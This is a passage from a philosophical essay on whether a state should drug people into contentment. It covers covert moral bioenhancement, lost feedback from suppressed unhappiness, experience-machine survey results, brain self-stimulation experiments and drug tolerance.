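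Consent becomes doubtful when the tablet is the default, for example when the state posts it to everyone who hasn't opted out. People who don't opt out may agree to take it, but they may also have forgotten or be afraid to refuse. A government worried about dissent could use the list of people who opted out. The soma ration is closest to this policy, since workers get it automatically and Bernard can decline it, though doing so makes him seem odd.

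*Compulsion* removes consent. When Bernard begs Mond not to send him to an island, Mond has three men carry him off for a dose of soma vapour. People who know that the state is drugging them can at least protest, and can allow for the drug when they judge their lives. If the state drugs them *covertly*, they can do neither. A woman who doesn't know she has been drugged will take her cheerfulness as evidence that things are going well.

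*Solving Happiness*, a blog post about governments' interest in wellbeing, cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who, like Wilkinson, started from people's disagreement about the good life. Berlin warned that a government that tried to settle this disagreement for everybody would probably end up coercing them, and he thought governments should only protect people from interference. His principle rules out compulsory and covert drugging, but it hardly applies to a subsidy, which interferes with nobody and can still make people dependent.

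### The argument from lost feedback

Unhappiness often has a cause that somebody could fix. Unhappy people complain, strike, move away or vote against the government. Their complaints give rulers information, and their strikes and votes give rulers a reason to act on it. An authority that can remove unhappiness directly loses the information and escapes the pressure, so it can keep failing people without finding out. Citizens lose information too, because a person may discover that her job or marriage is bad partly by being miserable in it.

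Suppose a council hires a careful repair firm for one housing estate and a cheap firm for another, then asks 400 tenants on each estate to rate their lives. The careful firm's tenants average 6, while the cheap firm's, who still have damp walls, average 5. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.3, so the council learns that the cheap firm is worse.

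Now suppose all the tenants take a drug. If the drug works as Pearce hopes, it raises everyone's baseline by two points and leaves their responses intact. The averages become 8 and 7, and the council can still see the gap. If the drug works more like soma, it lifts everyone to about 8 and makes damp affect them only a tenth as much as before. The averages become 8.0 and 7.9, a difference the council can't tell from chance, so it gives both estates to the cheap firm and reports the highest tenant happiness on record. If the council had paid for the drug itself, it would have raised its score by changing the tenants instead of repairing their homes. Any optimizer that can influence the measure it is trying to maximize poses this danger.

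How much feedback disappears therefore depends on the drug. Even Pearce's kind might remove some of it. If tenants ring the council only when they rate their lives below 5, raising their baseline by two points will stop most of the calls, even though the careful firm's tenants will still be a point happier.

The council could send inspectors with damp meters, which would restore the information but not the pressure to act on it, since contented tenants are unlikely to vote anyone out over a meter reading. A happiness maximizer also has to explain why the council should care about the readings. Part of her answer is that damp can make children ill, illness can shorten lives, and a government that can't detect its mistakes will probably produce less happiness in the end. She can therefore keep her aim and accept the argument from lost feedback as a reason to doubt that mass medication would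 produce the most happiness.

Her answer no longer works if the damp never makes anyone less happy. If the tenants stay healthy, keep taking the drug and die content at an ordinary age, then by her standard the council has not failed and has nothing to learn. A critic who still wants the walls repaired must think that decent housing, or a council that takes its tenants seriously, matters for some reason other than happiness.

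### Secret enhancement

The academic proposal that most resembles secret soma aims to improve people's morality instead of their happiness. *Moral bioenhancement* means using drugs or other biological methods to improve people's moral motives, for instance by making them more empathetic. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that humanity needs it because technology is making it easier for one malicious person to cause "ultimate harm", meaning the end of humanity or conditions so bad that life is not worth living. In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, Crutchfield (2018) argues that if the treatment should be compulsory, it should also be secret. He suggests it could be delivered through public water supplies, vaccines or the ventilation of public buildings.

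Crutchfield assumes that the treatment is safe, effective and necessary. He regards it as a public health measure and compares an open programme with a secret one by the values that public health ethicists use. He argues that some people would refuse an open programme, so more of the danger would remain, and the state would have to fine, isolate or imprison them. They would also suffer from knowing what the state had done to them. A secret programme needs no penalties and treats everyone alike. Crutchfield concedes that an open one does better on transparency and solidarity, and perhaps on trust, but he gives these less weight. He even argues that secrecy is better for autonomy, because people who don't know about the treatment can more easily embrace their new motives as their own. He defends only the conditional claim that if the treatment is compulsory, it should be secret, and he accepts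 that a reader who finds the secrecy intolerable may use his argument to reject compulsion.

Much of this also applies to happiness. A woman who learns that the state engineered her good mood may feel worse, so an authority that cared only about happiness would have a reason not to tell her. But Crutchfield can justify a great deal by the need to prevent the end of humanity, and an authority that promotes contentment has no such emergency to cite.

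Crutchfield's critics have mostly disputed how he weighs the considerations for and against secrecy. Alexander Zambrano, in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, questions whether moral bioenhancement is a public health matter and thinks autonomy favours openness. Crutchfield rejects both points in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019). Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, grants that public health values apply but asks how much safety secrecy would add. Austin-Eames compares the covert programme to a hypothetical government disguising Covid-19 vaccines as flu vaccines. Only about 3% of people in the UK refused the Covid vaccine in the summer of 2021, and Austin-Eames doubts that reaching them would have justified the deception and the damage if it were discovered. Many people might also be glad to know that everyone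 was becoming kinder. Austin-Eames remains undecided overall, but argues that people can dissent only from a programme they know about.

That last point seems to defeat Crutchfield's claim about liberty. He credits secrecy with avoiding prison sentences, but it does so by taking away the choice that those sentences would have punished. His test of autonomy is also too easy to pass, since Lenina embraces her attitudes as her own.

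The argument from lost feedback also counts against secrecy. In the version Crutchfield describes, doctors give children the treatment along with their vaccines. It never appears in their health records, and only a few people know about it. If it caused heart disease at fifty, almost nobody would know to suspect it. Crutchfield stipulates that the treatment is safe, but researchers usually learn whether a drug is safe in the long run by recording who has taken it.

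### Lithium in drinking water

Adding lithium to drinking water is a less fanciful case. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder, and it occurs naturally in some water supplies. Some researchers have suggested adding small amounts to other supplies if this proves to prevent suicides. A publicly announced programme would fall between a default and compulsion. People could avoid the lithium only by buying bottled water or a suitable filter, which is easier for the rich. Fluoridation is a precedent, but its purpose is to protect teeth rather than to affect the mind.

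Lithium is still easier to defend than soma, because its purpose would be to keep people alive, not to make them content with their government. The argument from lost feedback does have some force, since a rising suicide rate can reveal mass unemployment or failing hospitals. But the government should monitor unemployment and hospitals directly rather than let people die to keep the suicide rate informative.

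Some towns have natural lithium in their water, so their residents take the drug without any authority having decided to give it to them. The residents never agreed to this, but the council has no obvious reason to filter the lithium out. If adding the same amount to another town's water would be wrong, the wrong must lie in officials' deciding to act on people's minds without asking them, or in what officials might add next, since the lithium has the same effect in both towns. Someone who sees no moral difference between the two towns doesn't think the authority's power is the problem.

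### Whether a happy state would leave people free

Layard and De Neve say that a government aiming at wellbeing would respect freedom because people need it to be happy, and they defend rights in the same way. They consider a bystander who can save five people from a train by pushing a fat man off a bridge to his death. Counting lives seems to favour pushing him, but they ask how millions of people would feel about their own lives if such acts became acceptable, and conclude that a society needs rules that let its members flourish. In their view, legislators should create rights because rights promote wellbeing. The only natural right they recognize is that each person's feelings count equally.

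This gives a government in present-day Britain good reasons not to impose a happiness drug. People would resent it, distrust their doctors and worry about what came next. Secrecy would be reckless, since somebody would probably talk. According to the argument from lost feedback, a free and sometimes discontented public also helps a government correct its mistakes.

But most of these reasons depend on people minding. Suppose the government conditions children not to miss freedom and then gives everyone the drug. Older people hate this, and average wellbeing falls by one point for thirty years. After that, everyone is permanently one point happier than people are now. On Layard and De Neve's formula, with a discount of 1.5% a year and a constant population, the loss comes to about 24 WELLBYs per head and the gain to about 42, so the government should go ahead. If the unhappy transition lasted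 fifty years instead, the loss would be about 35 and the gain about 31, so it should not. Whether the formula restrains the government therefore depends on how quickly people stop caring about what they have lost.

A defender might answer that conditioning can never fully remove the need for freedom. Huxley gave this some support in 1958, when he wrote that the highest caste would have to be only lightly conditioned, because somebody must have new thoughts when circumstances change, and that some of its members would therefore become heretics. The state would kill, brainwash or exile them. But they would be few, so their total misery would be small compared with everybody else's contentment.

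The Deltas at the hospital are a harder case, because their conditioning is already complete. John asks them whether they want to be free, and they stare at him blankly. A Controller who followed Layard and De Neve would have no reason to free them, and the Controllers' trials in Ireland and Cyprus would give him some reason not to. The same concern for happiness that protects freedom in Britain would lead him to leave them as they are. Someone who objects to the authority's power can say that the Deltas are unfree however they feel. She can accept that their happiness is good for them, but she must give freedom some weight apart from happiness, so she too must reject step (1) of the argument.

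## What people choose when offered an experience machine

Surveys can help determine whether people value anything besides happiness. Nozick supposed that most people would refuse life in the experience machine, and for decades philosophers relied on his guess. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, lists more than two dozen who wrote or implied that the thought experiment refutes hedonism and similar theories. Experimenters have since put the choice to students, online workers and professional philosophers. The share who choose the machine ranges from about one in ten to nearly nine in ten, depending on how the experimenters describe the scenario.

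### Nozick's offer and its reverse

Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, surveyed four first-year university classes in August 2012, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84%) preferred reality.

Weijers also asked the students to explain their choice. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the terms of the offer, such as that the machine might break down. Another tenth found it scary or unnatural. Weijers puts their reaction down to an overactive imagination. The Encyclopedia's article on Nozick's machine calls this unfair, because the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Excluding the third who ignored the terms makes little difference, since about 44 of the remaining 57 students, or 77%, still refused. When the philosophers Frank Hindriks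 and Igor Douven tried a shorter wording in 2018, 71% refused.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard had already tried the opposite offer, first suggested by Adam Kolber in 1994, in which people imagine they are already in the machine and choose whether to leave. *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (Buscicchi 2021) reproduces one version. A man comes to your door and says that neurophysiologists have plugged your brain into someone else's experience machine by mistake, and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. You can stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to your real life.

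De Brigard gave different groups of about 24 undergraduates different accounts of that real life. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% of those told nothing about it wanted to go back, compared with 13% of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison in West Virginia. In a third group, told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, only 50% wanted to go back. With groups this small, the difference between the Monaco group and the group told nothing is one student.

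De Brigard added a version in which the visitor says that life outside is nothing like the life the person has known. This time 59% chose to stay in the machine.

### How a bias towards the present could produce these answers

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, a preference for the current state of affairs merely because it is current. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, connects this bias with the finding that people value a possible gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss.

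If losses feel twice as large as equal gains, that could keep people where they are. Suppose a woman's real life is worth 6 to her and a life in the machine would be worth 9. Entering would mean losing 6, which feels like losing 12, and gaining 9, so she stays out. If she had started in the machine, leaving would mean losing 9, which feels like losing 18, and gaining 6, so she would stay in. She moves only when the new life is more than twice as good as the old one. Real decisions are more complicated, since people who move usually take some of what they value with them, but the example shows that someone can refuse both to enter and to leave without caring about reality at all.

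The bias is well documented outside philosophy. Weijers describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded students at random with either a mug or a chocolate bar and then let them swap. About half the students should have received the reward they liked less, but only about 10% swapped. In another study, researchers asked electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some customers had an expensive, reliable supply and others had a cheap, unreliable one. About 60% of each group chose the combination they already had, and 6% chose the other group's.

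Related habits may also affect the choice. Buscicchi mentions the wish to avoid regret and the wish to be consistent with past choices. Someone who once insisted on finding out whether her partner was unfaithful may infer that she is a person who wants the truth, and refuse the machine for that reason. Someone who refuses for fear of regret has forgotten that, once inside, she wouldn't know there was anything to regret.

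### What a reversed offer can show

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a general check for this bias, the *reversal test*. If people object to a change in one direction and also to the opposite change, they need to explain why the present position is the best one. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely cause of both objections.

The surveys can be set side by side for this purpose.

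| Where the person starts | Real life on offer | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| In reality | Their own (Weijers) | 16% |
| In reality | Their own (Hindriks and Douven) | 29% |
| In reality | Almost wholly unpleasant (Hindriks and Douven) | 26% |
| In the machine | Not described (De Brigard) | 46% |
| In the machine | Prison (De Brigard) | 87% |
| In the machine | Millionaire artist in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |

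The sharpest contrast is between the prison scenario and the unpleasant future that Hindriks and Douven described. In both surveys, people choose between a pleasant life in the machine and a miserable one outside it. About a quarter choose the machine in the unpleasant future scenario, where they start outside it, and nearly nine in ten choose it in the prison scenario, where they start inside. Layard and De Neve's prisoner in the rat-infested cell also starts inside, so even if almost everyone would stay, their choice is weaker evidence than it seems of how they weigh happiness against reality.

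In the Monaco scenario, the artist's life is real and sounds delightful, so someone who cared only about pleasure and someone who cared only about reality should both want to leave. Half the students chose to stay, which neither value easily explains.

None of this shows that people are indifferent to reality. Imagine that some people would choose reality wherever they started, some would choose the machine wherever they started, and the rest would stay put. Only people who favour the machine would accept Nozick's offer, and in Weijers's survey that was 16%. Only people who favour reality would leave the machine, and when De Brigard gave no details that was 54%. So the share who stay put is

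100% − 16% − 54% = 30%

On these figures, people who favour reality outnumber those who favour the machine by more than three to one, even after allowing for the bias. Other pairs of results put the share who stay put anywhere from 17% to 43%. The estimate is very rough, because the samples came from different countries and a result of 54% among 24 students could easily be twenty points out. Reversing the offer lets us infer what people value if they move, but not if they stay put in both directions.

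### Choosing for Boris

De Brigard's reversal keeps the bias but turns it in favour of the machine. Weijers tried to design a scenario that favoured neither the machine nor reality. In it, a stranger named Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked survey participants which choice would be best for Boris, leaving aside his family, friends and society.

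About 55% of roughly eighty students said Boris should choose the machine. With so few respondents, this is indistinguishable from an even split, but it is far above the 16% who accepted Nozick's offer.

Intermediate versions of the scenario show where the difference of about 40 points came from. Removing features of Nozick's story that Weijers thought irrelevant, while still asking about the reader's own life, accounted for about 16 points. Asking about a stranger instead added about 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between machine and reality added another 12. Status quo bias may therefore explain much of the resistance to Nozick's machine, but about 28 of the 40 points came before Weijers changed anyone's starting point.

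Rowland (2017) objects in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that Boris's machine life is also far more enjoyable than his real one. Someone can believe that reality is good for people in itself and still think such a large gain in pleasure outweighs losing it. Rowland calls this view "pleasure-weighted non-hedonism" and argues that De Brigard's results fit it, since many more people wanted to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

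To test this, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Seventy-three of them, or 90%, said Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight either seemed to have ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey had no box for saying that the choice made no difference, which is what a convinced hedonist believes. The Encyclopedia treats this as a serious mistake. Rowland replies, persuasively, that indifferent people would have split about evenly between the two boxes, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it didn't matter.

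A harder objection, which also applies to the comparison of Molly and Polly, is what Weijers calls the *freebie problem*. Suppose a respondent is 95% sure that only pleasure matters, and thinks there is a 5% chance that contact with reality adds a point a year to the value of Boris's life. When both lives are equally happy, choosing reality adds an expected 0.05 of a point a year and gives up no happiness, so she chooses it. If the machine offers three extra points of happiness, she chooses the machine. A respondent who is certain that reality is worth two points a year would make the same two choices. Researchers therefore can't tell from these surveys whether someone is a near-hedonist or cares a great deal about reality.

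A version in which the machine made Boris only half a point happier would distinguish them, because only the near-hedonist would take the half-point. Rowland already has some evidence on this, since most respondents explained their choice by saying that reality matters in itself. The freebie problem also doesn't explain why 45% of Weijers's students wanted Boris to give up a much more enjoyable life.

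The word "happy" may also cause trouble. In Rowland's story, Boris will be as happy in the machine as outside it. The Encyclopedia mentions experimental evidence that the ordinary concept of happiness is evaluative, so that people do not cleanly separate being happy from living well. A respondent who uses the word this way may doubt that a deluded man could be as happy as an undeluded one. She would then choose reality partly because she thinks it would make Boris happier, which the survey was supposed to rule out. The survey might have avoided this by stating how pleasant each life would feel, hour by hour.

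### Whether people want reality or each other

Staying put is not always irrational. Weijers himself illustrates the problem with a story called the *Trip to Reality*. You are at a conference on the experience machine when someone tells you that you are already in one. You take a pill that wakes you up and find that reality is much like the life you knew, but a little duller. Nearly all your friends and family are in machines of their own or never existed. Your father is there, but after a few conversations you realize he isn't the man you knew as Dad. Weijers says far more people choose the machine when given this story than when given Nozick's.

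De Brigard took this as a sign of status quo bias. Basil Smith, a philosopher who ran his own surveys in 2011, objected that leaving the machine meant losing specific things that people value, above all their relationships and their home. Someone who goes back into the machine to be with her family has a good reason, even if she is wrong to think of them as her family. When Smith stressed that people would have to start their lives over in reality, 71% stayed in the machine. His results suggest that such losses made the bias in De Brigard's surveys look larger than it was. Weijers accepts this, though he thinks some bias remains.

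In later surveys, presented in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers tested the importance of relationships directly. He offered 140 Americans on Mechanical Turk a revised version of Nozick's machine. It would provide a much more enjoyable life, free of illness and disability, with improved versions of their favourite people but no real people. When asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again, and 68% of this group said they should accept.

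Weijers concludes that reality loses about half its value when the people in it are gone. A hedonist would point out that it also becomes much less pleasant, since anyone who stays outside will be lonely. The survey therefore can't show whether people wanted their real friends or just company. More strikingly, 32% of respondents still thought they should stay out, even though nobody they loved would ever come back.

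In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) proposes a thought experiment in which you would be equally happy in reality or in an experience machine. Every other human being is gone. You can stay in your familiar, real surroundings or enter a machine that simulates the continuation of your old relationships. Weijers expects people to choose the simulated relationships, and infers that people matter more than reality. He gives no survey results, and some people might well find the simulated reunion unbearable to contemplate.

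In the 2018 surveys, people who were more interested in virtual reality, or who had felt more depressed in the past week, were more likely to say they should plug in. Weijers warned that some of these associations may be due to chance, because he tested many characteristics without correcting for how many he tested. The association with depression fits Hawkins's view that a critic of hedonism can agree that a person with a bad enough life should plug in.

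### Whether a survey can test such a choice

Smith also complained that De Brigard's groups were small, that his paper gave few details of how he ran the surveys, and that his respondents were all students. Weijers used larger groups, but they were students too. He replies that Smith's own sample, which covered two countries and a wider mix of people, gave a result fairly close to De Brigard's.

Smith's deeper complaint is that no survey could work, because a person ticking a box in a lecture hall is not in the state of mind of someone about to give up her life for a machine. Weijers and Buscicchi reply that this detachment is an advantage, since a detached respondent will judge more rationally. They say the surveys are meant to improve philosophers' use of such judgements, not to predict what frightened people would do.

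Their reply is reasonable if the question is what has value. A government considering whether to license an experience machine would also want to know how many people would use it, and Smith is surely right to be doubtful on that question. Detachment may also distort judgements of value. Respondents can easily recommend the machine to Boris because the survey doesn't name his friends and describes his real life mainly as the place where he was least happy.

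Some people already spend much of their time in simulated worlds. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) returns to his argument that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the machine, and adds the example of Second Life, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment. This example is a useful supplement to the surveys because it involves real behaviour. But Second Life users know where they are, meet other real people and can log out, so they give up much less than they would in Nozick's machine.

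In 2018, Guido Löhr tested whether expertise matters by giving several versions of the machine to philosophers and to people without philosophical training. None of the respondents above is an expert, and a defender of Nozick could say that philosophers' judgements should perhaps count for more because they have practice in setting aside irrelevant details. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent from one version to the next. Some of the people who chose reality gave reasons that broke the rules of the example or added to them, such as a philosopher who wrote that his girlfriend would be sad. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers gave reasons of this kind, compared with 39% of the others.

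Löhr's study is good evidence that philosophers don't follow instructions better than other people, but weaker evidence that they are confused about value. Refusing the machine for oneself while recommending it to a stranger isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a person who has a happy marriage and knows nothing about the stranger's may have good reason to answer differently. Philosophers also know what the textbooks say before they take the survey. Buscicchi thinks this gives them a bias of their own, since most textbooks have treated the argument for refusing as settled.

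### The pill

The survey most relevant to the Brave New World objection concerns a drug. Hindriks and Douven offered people an "experience pill" as well as the machine. They would take the pill every day for the rest of their lives, and it would make their experiences almost exclusively pleasurable with no long-term harm to their health. Fifty-three per cent accepted the pill, compared with 29% for the machine.

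Buscicchi argues that the two results aren't comparable because the pill leaves people in the world, so they are choosing between pleasure and having feelings that fit their situation, rather than between pleasure and reality. This is right, and it makes the pill a poor test of Nozick's claim but a much better test of soma than the machine is. People who accept the pill keep their family, their job and true beliefs about both, but give up the fit between feelings and events that the President's Council wanted to protect.

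About half of the respondents were willing to give that up. The drug they accepted is also closer to the uniform bliss that Pearce rejects than to the higher baseline he recommends. Yet three quarters of the Australians in the survey Frey described said they would never take a happiness drug. It is hard to believe that far more people would take a pill every day for life than would ever try one. The populations and the wording differed, and given the contrast, neither figure can safely be quoted as the public's view of soma.

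Nozick's explanation doesn't apply to the 47% who refused the pill, because they weren't being asked to leave reality. Some may have cared whether their feelings fit the facts, others may have distrusted the promise about their health, and others may have preferred their present mood because it was theirs. Reversing the scenario would help distinguish these motives. A doctor could tell people that their cheerfulness has always come from a tablet in their breakfast cereal, and ask whether they want to stop taking it. If most people would keep taking it, attachment to their present mood would explain the refusals better than a belief that happiness should fit the facts.

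In 2021, Kelly Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides a constant high, similar to that of heroin, with no simulated life. When she asked whether this was a good future that people should want to bring about, 5.3% said yes.

The Encyclopedia doubts that this refutes hedonism about wellbeing. A question about everybody may prompt a moral judgement instead of a judgement about what is good for each person, and some participants may have imagined the high as boring or disgusting. But step (4) of the Brave New World objection is a moral judgement about what an authority should do, so a survey about the future of the world bears on it more directly than a survey about Boris. Inglis's result supports the step, at least for pure pleasure. It doesn't show how people would judge a world where everybody had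 an ordinary life and a very good pill.

### From what people choose to what is good for them

Weijers and Nicholls (2018) argue that these experiments defeat two premises of the argument from refusal. The first is that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality when they set aside their duties to others. The second is that this preference is best explained by their valuing reality for its own sake. The evidence against the first is strong, since 42% of Americans accepted a cleaned-up version of Nozick's machine for themselves. The evidence against the second is less decisive. Changing the starting point changes many people's answers, but Rowland's respondents overwhelmingly chose reality when Boris would lose no happiness, and many of Weijers's students chose it even when Boris would lose a lot.

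Even if later surveys showed that nearly everyone values reality for its own sake, hedonism could still be true. People can want something that does them no good, as Silverstein's smokers do. Hedonism also would not follow if everyone chose the machine, because they might all be choosing badly.

The results are more useful to a government than to a theorist of wellbeing. An official who follows Haybron and Tiberius needs to know how much happiness people would give up to stay in touch with reality. The surveys suggest that most would give up some, but that perhaps half would not give up a great deal. The official therefore has a better case for letting adults buy the pill than for putting it in the water supply, because any uniform policy would override the values of a very large number of people.

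Status quo bias means that a poll about the machine depends on when it is taken. Many people will refuse the machine beforehand partly because it is new, but once connected, many will want to stay partly because they are already there. Many of De Brigard's students said they would stay in a machine if they learned that a stranger had connected them by accident. Mustapha Mond could therefore hold an honest referendum on the World State and win it easily. A fairer poll would ask people who had lived both ways for long enough to be used to each, much as Mill recommended for comparing pleasures. A Delta could not take part in that poll, because Deltas are conditioned from before birth and know only one way of life.

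## Whether drugs or brain stimulation could keep people content

Mond could count on winning his referendum only if soma kept working throughout a voter's life, and real drugs rarely work that long. A government seeking the greatest total happiness would have to subtract the side effects that Layard and De Neve find in every known mood drug and consider how long the good mood lasts. If the mood soon fades, or the drug does people more harm than good, step (2) of the objection fails, and a defender of happiness could reject the World State because its methods would leave people less happy.

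### Rats that stimulated their own brains

The psychologist James Olds discovered in the early 1950s that rats will work to have their brains stimulated, and he and Peter Milner published the finding in 1954. The National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999) describes how he made the discovery. He put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open enclosure and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. Olds then put rats in a box where they could press a pedal to get the current themselves. They learned to do this within a minute or two, and then pressed once or twice a second.

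Later experimenters tested how much animals would endure for this reward, many of them by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the base of the brain. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats will run uphill over hurdles or endure electric shocks to their feet to reach the lever, and may press it for 24 hours or more until they collapse from exhaustion. The review also includes an unpublished story about a macaque that gripped its control so hard that the experimenter could not pull it away. A mechanic at the air-force base solved the problem with a motor built to retract an aircraft's landing gear.

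The term "wireheading" comes from these experiments, and people now also apply it to machines. The experiments measured only how hard the animals would work for the current, and a rat can't report whether it enjoys what it is working for. So they didn't show that Olds had found the brain's pleasure centre or that a stimulated rat was in ecstasy, though many readers thought they did.

### Patients with a button

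The psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University in New Orleans, gave similar controls to some of his human patients, who could report what they felt. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes an experiment his group published in 1963. They put electrodes into eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain, labelled them rewarding or aversive, and gave him a lever and a button to operate them. As he pressed, they changed which electrodes the controls operated and adjusted the current.

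Heath's best-known patient was a gay man, code-named B-19, whom he was trying to make heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's account. In one three-hour session, B-19 stimulated his septal region, an area deep in the front of the brain, 1,200 times, about once every nine seconds. On other occasions he stimulated it 900 and 1,500 times, and he protested whenever the staff took the device away. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal.

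The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach doubted that such patients enjoyed themselves much. They re-examined B-19's case in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure* (2008), and another Scientific American article summarizes their view. The current made B-19 want sex, but it did not bring him to orgasm by itself, and he never expressed real contentment while stimulating himself. This is hard to reconcile with the feelings Heath listed, and Heath had an interest in making the treatment look successful. Yet *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, Heath's 1963 report on two other patients, partly supports their doubt, since its data indicated that patients will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

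*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986) describes a later case unconnected to Heath. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode on the right side of her thalamus, a relay station for sensation, to treat chronic pain, and she discovered that it also produced erotic feelings. According to details quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she liked to keep the current at 75% of the maximum and add short bursts at full strength, though these never led to orgasm.

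Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes the woman's next two years. She spent whole days stimulating her brain, lost interest in her husband and children, and often neglected to wash. The stimulation repeatedly disturbed her heart rhythm. By the time her family pressed her to get help, she had an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

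Her case shows that stimulation can lead a person to neglect nearly everything else they care about, but it is less clear that she was happy. A happiness maximizer would have no reason to want such a device unless it made her happy, and even then would have to weigh her pleasure against her family's distress and her own poor health.

### Wanting and liking

Berridge has a theory of how somebody could press a button all day without being very happy. In *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being*, Berridge and Kringelbach distinguish *liking*, the pleasure a reward gives, from *wanting*, the motivation to get it, and from *learning*, which includes predicting future rewards from past ones. In ordinary life these follow each other in a cycle. A hungry man wants his dinner, likes it while he eats, and then feels full and stops.

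Researchers can measure liking in creatures that can't talk by watching their faces. Newborn babies stick out their tongues and lick their lips at a sweet taste, and gape and wrinkle their noses at a bitter one. Rats make similar faces. Experimenters injected tiny drops of drugs into different parts of rats' brains and watched how the animals reacted to sugar. Drugs that act like the brain's own opioids or cannabinoids made the rats like sweetness more, but only if the drop landed in one of a few small "hedonic hotspots". The same injection just outside a hotspot did not have this effect.

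Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, attribute wanting to a large and widely distributed system in which the chemical messenger dopamine has a central part. An electrode is therefore more likely to hit this system than a smaller pleasure hotspot. If it does, each burst of current makes the lever more attractive, so the animal keeps pressing whether or not the current feels good. Berridge and Kringelbach conclude that the famous "pleasure electrodes" probably caused little real pleasure, and perhaps only wanting.

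Some human evidence supports the distinction. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, reports that L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, does not make people rate their pleasures more highly. He also describes an experiment in which people addicted to cocaine worked for infusions of the drug, and chose them over salt water, even when the dose was too low to feel. Silverstein's smokers, who crave cigarettes that give them no pleasure, are therefore more realistic than they first seem.

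If Berridge is right, an official can't judge a happiness drug by how eagerly people take it. A drug that increased wanting but not pleasure would sell very well, and its users would fight anyone who took it away, as the Deltas fight John. Under a simple desire theory of wellbeing, the drug would be good for its users because they would keep getting what they most wanted, but under hedonism it might be nearly worthless.

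The theory doesn't rule out a device that produces real pleasure. Opioids act on the hotspots, which is presumably one reason people enjoy them, and a better electrode might reach the hotspots too. The trouble with opioids comes with continued use.

### Tolerance and withdrawal

*Tolerance* means that the same dose has less effect over time. A drug pushes some process in the brain away from its usual level, and the brain gradually pushes back, for instance by making the receptors on which the drug acts fewer or less sensitive. *Withdrawal* is what a person feels when she stops the drug while her brain is still pushing back. A simple model treats her mood as

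mood = usual mood + effect of the drug − compensation by the brain

As an invented example, suppose her usual mood is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, the drug adds 2, and the compensation grows to 1.5 over some months.

| Stage | Sum | Mood |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drug | 6 | 6 |
| First dose | 6 + 2 | 8 |
| After some months | 6 + 2 − 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Just after stopping | 6 − 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Long after stopping | 6 | 6 |

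After some months the drug raises her mood by only half a point. But if she skips it for a day, her mood falls by two points, so she will probably think that she can't do without it. This weakens the claim, often made by defenders of a voluntary drug, that a person can always stop and compare. She would have to wait until her brain stopped compensating, and she would feel worse than usual the whole time. If she increases the dose instead, her brain may compensate further, and she may end up taking more and more, as Linda does with soma.

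The brain compensates more for some drugs than for others. If compensation stopped at half a point in the example, she would have a lasting gain of a point and a half. Taking a drug only now and then gives the brain less time to adjust, so compensation is less of a problem with an occasional soma holiday than with a nightly tablet.

Some enthusiasts say that electrodes avoid tolerance. *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, an online essay with much the same programme as Pearce's, accepts that feedback in the nervous system normally stops good moods from lasting, but claims that stimulating the brain's pleasure centres never becomes less pleasurable. The essay cites no measurements of pleasure over time. Its most striking evidence is that rats keep pressing for a day and a night, but on Berridge's theory this may show only that they still want the stimulation. Berridge and Kringelbach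 suggest that some kinds of brain stimulation may lack the phase in which an animal has had enough. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who treats depression with electrodes, told Frank that stimulating the reward system would produce people who demanded more and more current.

### Antidepressants in people who are not depressed

Antidepressants seem the closest thing to soma, since millions of people take them every day for years. Trials in healthy volunteers are a better test of whether they could keep people content than trials in patients with depression, because a drug might relieve depression and do nothing for people without it.

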